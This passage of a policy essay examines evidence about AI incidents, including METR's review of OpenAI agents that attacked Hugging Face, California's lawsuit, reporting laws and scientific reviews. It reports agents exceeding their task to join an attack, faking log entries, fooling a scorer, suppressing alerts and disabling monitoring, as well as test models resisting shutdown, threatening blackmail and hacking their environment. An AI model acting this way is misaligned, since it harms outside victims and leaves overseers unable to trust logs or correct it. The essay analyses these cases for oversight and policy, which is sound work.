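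METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. In AISI's July incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise. OpenAI would find it harder to excuse its agents' behaviour on those grounds.

OpenAI argued in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought some of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing them was outside the investigation's scope. METR also could not rerun the events with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and restricted access to it. AISI, by contrast, recreated its own incident with Mythos 5 and varied the conditions. METR's account is therefore stronger evidence of what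 happened than of what caused it or would have prevented it.

### How OpenAI's control of the logs limited METR

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To analyse the material, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

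OpenAI set the dates METR's investigation covered, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it had handled the incident, or a later attack in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

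The choice of data mattered as much as the redactions. METR first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR then expanded and revised its report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, but a company that wanted to limit an investigation could have stopped after the two days originally planned.

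METR checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both.

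A log can also be wrong even if the developer is completely honest, because the agents it records may tamper with it. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, and by the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to alter it. METR found only small, obvious fakes and thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, but could not rule it out.

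The material was also too much for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis contained errors that METR took some time to notice, and METR was not confident that it would have detected deliberate deception.

METR could only ask OpenAI for data, whereas government investigators take custody of the flight recorders after an air crash. METR acknowledged that while drafting and editing the report, it had considered that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but it stood by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR had called on companies before the report to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

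Victims sometimes have records that the developer does not control. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found the same in OpenAI's transcripts. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's espionage report this way, because Anthropic did not name the organisations the hackers had breached.

### How California uses the evidence

State attorneys general can demand records that a company would not volunteer. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI's records of the intrusion, and the Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition calling for more transparency. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

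The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and some already have much more support than others.

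| Statement in the complaint | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | METR's investigation | An outside finding from data that OpenAI supplied |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account | An admission, according to the complaint |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | What OpenAI told Bonta's office | An alleged admission, without published details of each case |
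| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier warning signs | OpenAI's report admits that it missed or failed to act on some | Partly admitted |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Bonta's interpretation of the evidence | An allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI's public statements, compared with what happened | An allegation |

METR's figures show that the incident was large and that the agents coordinated, but not that OpenAI should have foreseen it. METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The best public evidence that the incident was foreseeable is OpenAI's admission that it had missed warnings. Companies that follow this case may decide to admit less in future, which is one reason not to depend on voluntary reports.

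Without a definition of losing control, a legislator cannot tell whether the 80 cases resembled the Hugging Face attack or were mostly brief, harmless escapes. The complaint's account of the admission also gives no total number of test runs, so the figure does not show how often agents escape.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). This allegation is easier to test than a claim about foreseeability, because a court can compare the framework with the company's records.

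Those records are in dispute. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

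If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal documents and can question employees under oath, neither of which METR could do. The state is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation.

### What developers must report

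The EU and California both require incident reports, but they define a reportable incident differently.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model |
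| Deadline | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for imminent risks |

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One possible gap is that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.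 If an incident involved only unreleased models, a company could argue that it did not have to report it. The AI Office might disagree, since companies are expected under the Code to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the company's argument would be strongest for internal models, which outsiders know least about.

SB 53 fits the Hugging Face case even less well. Late amendments limited several categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, and the law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

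Under the remaining category, deception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents had tried to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as one of the developer's controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That episode is a closer match, but someone would still have to judge whether it materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

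New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours of discovery, according to Cravath (2026). Under both state laws, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a short deadline helps only if the developer is looking for incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

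Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. These rules protect trade secrets and security, and may make companies more willing to report. But legislators will not be able to connect an incident with a company's published safety framework, and the office may have to leave out much detail to keep companies anonymous, since only a few build frontier models.

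Year-to-year changes in the totals could also mislead. Suppose 200 reportable incidents occur in one year and developers detect and report 20% of them, or 40. The next year there are 150 incidents, but better monitoring raises the share reported to 40%, or 60. The summary would show a 50% increase although incidents had fallen by a quarter. To interpret such a change, legislators would need to know how much the companies used their models and how closely they monitored them, and SB 53 does not require an incident report to include either.

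## Scientific reviews written for policymakers

Incident reports, system cards and test results reach a legislature piecemeal and often conflict. In a scientific review, researchers collect these findings, judge how strong the evidence is for each claim and record where experts disagree. Committee staff can then quote a sentence from the review, citing a page number and well-known authors. But reviewers seldom run their own tests, so they cannot fill the gaps left by tests that nobody ran or results that companies withheld.

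Policymakers do seem to read reviews. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), which uses the Overton database of policy documents, found that these documents had cited more than 8% of review articles at least once, a higher share than for any other type of publication. But they were slow to take up new research, citing 6.47% of publications from 2010 and only 0.78% of those from 2019. Some of the gap exists because the newer work had had less time to attract attention. Still, a nine-year delay in AI would mean that legislatures were now relying on research about models from 2017.

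A review can also give political opponents a common starting point. Tran and colleagues cite research on congressional committees and think tanks which found that the two political sides rely on largely different scientific papers. Only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known review of AI risk is the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026, but California's legislators worked from the first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition as the work of 96 independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The experts included an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

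A sceptical legislator might trust the report less because Bengio had campaigned for SB 1047. But one person would find it hard to steer a panel that so many governments helped to choose. The authors also recorded their disagreements, which the signatories of an open letter cannot do.

The review graded risks by the strength of the evidence. It found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. Bommasani and colleagues summarized its evidence for a second group of risks as "unclear but growing". This group included large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought such harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

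Representative Lofgren had made a similar distinction in her letter about SB 1047 and used it to argue for dealing with the proven harms first. Bengio's group instead saw an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early on limited evidence may lead to measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in what AI can do, perhaps until it is too late to prevent the harm.

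Whether to act now or wait for more evidence depends heavily on how soon the danger could arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, that it would do $50 billion of damage, that precautions costing $1 billion would prevent it, and that a year of research would settle whether it is real. If a real danger has a 5% chance of striking during that year, waiting has an expected cost of about $0.35 billion, including any later precautions, which is less than the $1 billion cost of acting now. If that chance is 50%, the expected cost of waiting rises to about $2.6 billion, and the legislature should act at once.

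The calculation also assumes that the year produces an answer. If nobody collects the evidence, the legislature will face the same choice a year later, having run the risk without learning anything. This is the best argument for evidence-seeking rules, and Bommasani and colleagues adopted it.

### How the California Report defined evidence

Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report after he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June, and took no position on any particular bill.

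In medicine, evidence-based policy often gives priority to randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI was too immature for such a rule. They accepted any systematic analysis as evidence if it paid attention to emerging science and to the setting in which people use the technology. Their definition includes historical comparisons, modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

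The nuclear example is weaker support than it seems, because physicists could predict the power of a bomb from a well-tested theory of the reactions inside it, and nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will do. The broad definition is still sensible, since a narrower one would have excluded nearly everything known about catastrophic AI risk. But it only determines what evidence a legislator may consider, and the report sets no standard for how strong that evidence must be before the state restricts a model.

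Bommasani and colleagues told policymakers to centre their reasoning on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds compared with older technology such as search engines.

The second is "trust but verify". Developers understand their models best, so the state should use their knowledge, but outsiders should be able to check what they claim. At the time, developers often disclosed little that outsiders could check. The report cites an index of developers' openness, which Bommasani helped create. On average, companies scored 47% for what they disclosed about risks, 31% for their safeguards and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Their terms of service also often prohibited outside safety research. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, alongside duties to disclose.

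### The evidence that had grown since the veto

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft three months earlier. They relied mostly on documents from three developers.

| Source | Who produced it | What the California Report took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings, February 2025 | OpenAI | "Medium" risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy |
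| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, February 2025 | Anthropic | A substantial probability that the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Google | The model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks |
| o3 and o4-mini system card, April 2025 | OpenAI | Models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats |
| Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards |
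| Virology test | Outside researchers | o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists |
| Chess experiments | Palisade Research, a nonprofit | Two models tried to hack their environment to win |

Some of the evidence on loss of control combined work by AI developers and outside researchers. For example, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model included a test that built on work by Apollo Research. When the test led the model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. The report also cites new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested.

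The list is less varied than its length suggests. Its second Anthropic entry does little to confirm what the first appears to predict, because Anthropic had planned the ASL-3 protections before it had the test results.

Most of the entries also do not measure marginal risk, although the report recommends that policymakers put that first. Outperforming virologists on a test shows that a model knows a lot of virology, but not that a novice with the model would get further than a novice with a search engine. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 made roughly that comparison, but the passage on new evidence omits it.

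Even so, the list was much better evidence than the Legislature had in 2024. Within about four months, three competing companies had reported that their models were approaching the companies' own thresholds, and an outside test of biological knowledge supported those reports. Li's part in the report also made its conclusion more persuasive, because she had opposed SB 1047 and had no obvious motive to find that the danger had grown. This evidence was a sound basis for making companies disclose more, but it would have been a weak basis for banning a model, because each company said the danger was close or could not be ruled out, and none had demonstrated it.

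### From the California Report to SB 53

Committee staff cited no results from developers' tests when SB 1047 was before the Legislature, but they did use developers' documents in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Staff opened that analysis with the evidence dilemma and asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur". They quoted the Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 documents, naming the companies, and used them to argue that developers should publish the thresholds they use to judge danger, so that outsiders could test models against the same thresholds. Senator Wiener accepted the proposed amendment.

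A reader of that analysis could tell which companies had supplied the evidence. The origin was harder to see in other places.

| Where the claim appeared | How it described the evidence | Developer origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | Companies' "own reporting" showed jumps in capability | Stated, with documents |
| Wiener's statement in the July analysis | The report emphasised "growing evidence" of severe harm | Missing |
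| Draft finding in the July version of the bill | "Growing evidence" of possible catastrophic risks | Missing |
| Staff's argument for publishing thresholds, July | Quotations from Google and OpenAI | Stated, with documents |
| Wiener at the September hearing | Concerns that had "sort of come out from the labs" | Stated loosely |
| Wiener's press release, September | The "own reporting" passage, with company names added | Stated |

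The draft finding, which would have put the claim into the bill itself, omitted both the source and a qualification. In the California Report's summary of Bengio's review, the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing". The draft finding listed the same risks but kept only "growing". Both words matter to a legislator, because evidence can grow substantially and still be too weak to settle a question.

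Staff also went beyond their sources on biological weapons. They wrote, without citing a source, that a frontier model can guide a user in making a previously unknown pathogen with deadly capabilities. OpenAI's system card, which they quoted a few pages later, described the models as only on the cusp of helping novices create *known* biological threats. A year later, Anthropic still judged that a far stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons. The staff's sentence about unknown pathogens was still there when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again in September 2025.

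Staff also made their description of an experiment from Anthropic's system card more accurate. In July, they wrote that Claude "blackmailed the engineer" who was about to replace it. In September, they wrote that the model had "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer", which better describes what a model can do in a staged test. Both versions named the system card.

Little of this detail reached the members at the September hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener what the worst scenario was. Wiener mentioned weapons and attacks on banks or the electric grid, and attributed such concerns to "the labs". Nobody asked which laboratory had found what, and the committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

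Senator Scott Wiener's press release *What They Are Saying*, published while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, was more careful. It quotes the sentence about companies' own reporting and adds "including OpenAI and Anthropic" in brackets. Naming the companies was good advocacy, but it also let readers see where the warning came from and discount it if they distrusted the firms' motives.

By September, a senator's statement, a draft finding and a press release had all repeated a scientific review's claim that the evidence had grown. The review based that claim mainly on five company documents. A legislator who saw the claim in all four places might have thought that four independent sources agreed.

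### What tobacco and oil companies hid

Bommasani and colleagues used two historical cases to explain why California should not depend on what companies choose to publish. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But one executive stated that "doubt is our product," and in public the companies stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies.

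The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually revealed the companies' internal research. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

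The oil industry's evidence of climate risk consisted of forecasts. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming, and the California Report puts their accuracy at 63% to 83%, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In 1980, six months after a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

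Oil is the closer parallel to frontier AI, because the worst harm lay in the future and the companies knew about it from models and simulations. The oil case also supports the report's broad definition of evidence, since a legislature that accepted only observed damage would have ignored forecasts that proved largely right. An important difference is that university scientists could study the climate without an oil company's permission, and they reached the same conclusions, whereas much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is available only to people the developer lets in.

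Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against equating AI companies with either industry. They did not suggest that the motives were the same, and they noted that many AI companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Their list of evidence supports that caution, because it consists largely of AI companies reporting bad news about their own products, which tobacco companies avoided doing for decades. But a company can still publish one worrying result and withhold another, and only someone with access to both would know.

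Their choice of cases has a weakness they do not discuss. Besides tobacco and oil, they describe the security flaws of the early internet and the successful regulation of pesticides, buildings and seat belts. The danger was real in all six cases. None shows a legislature taking precautions against a danger that turned out to be small, which is half of the evidence dilemma. A reader who relies only on these cases will therefore tend to overrate predictions of disaster.

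Assembly staff cited both the tobacco and energy cases but left out the caution that accompanied them. They used tobacco to support the bill's transparency reports. In July they used the energy industry to support compulsory outside audits, adding that no teacher lets students grade their own exams. By September, staff still cited tobacco, but amendments had removed the audits and a duty to report to the state when a model first crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. As a result, SB 53 relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

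### Reviews built on unreviewed research

Very little of the evidence listed in the California Report had been peer reviewed. Companies publish system cards themselves, and AI researchers often release papers as preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) cites an estimate that peer review takes six months to two years. A review for policymakers that accepted only peer-reviewed evidence would mostly cover models that companies had already replaced.

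Suh and colleagues measured how common the practice has become among academics. They searched a database of journals for papers from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy", and found 6,252 from the United States, 6,165 from Europe and 1,045 from South Korea. The share of each year's papers that cited at least one paper from the main preprint archive for computer science grew in all three regions. It rose sharply in the United States around the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, and steadily in South Korea.

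These figures show what scholars cite, which is only a rough guide to what governments read. A paper that cites one preprint counts the same as a paper that cites fifty. The search may also have included technical papers, because AI researchers use "policy" to mean the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Tran and colleagues' count of preprints in comments to US agencies is closer to policymaking.

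Preprints reach legislators directly. Both Assembly analyses of SB 53 cite one about a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. Staff mention no comparison group that used only a search engine, so the exercise as described cannot show how much the chatbots added. A peer reviewer might have asked for such a group, but so could a committee consultant applying the California Report's test of marginal risk. Asking how much the chatbots added is probably more useful to a legislature than asking whether a journal has accepted the paper.

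### The EU's scientific panel

A review soon goes out of date, and its authors can use only what others have published or agreed to share. The EU has a standing group of experts with a formal role in enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that the panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, in a personal capacity, to give the AI Office independent advice on general-purpose models.

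Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert can therefore cover a model below the Act's threshold for computing power, which addresses Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models.

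"Reason to suspect" is a low evidentiary standard, which is appropriate because an alert does not restrict anyone. Ordering a company to reduce a risk requires the stronger standard of "serious and substantiated concern". The Act requires more evidence as the consequences for the company become more serious, an approach that neither SB 1047's supporters nor its critics had proposed in 2024.

After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel's members contributed to the questions that the AI Office is requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to answer about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the office's requests for information covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. California's attorney general accuses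 OpenAI of withholding a full list of such incidents.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions, and they discussed where to begin work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Bengio's and Li's groups had to work with what companies had decided to publish. The panel will also depend on developers for most of its facts, but its members can ask for missing evidence, and a company that gives the AI Office a misleading answer risks a fine.
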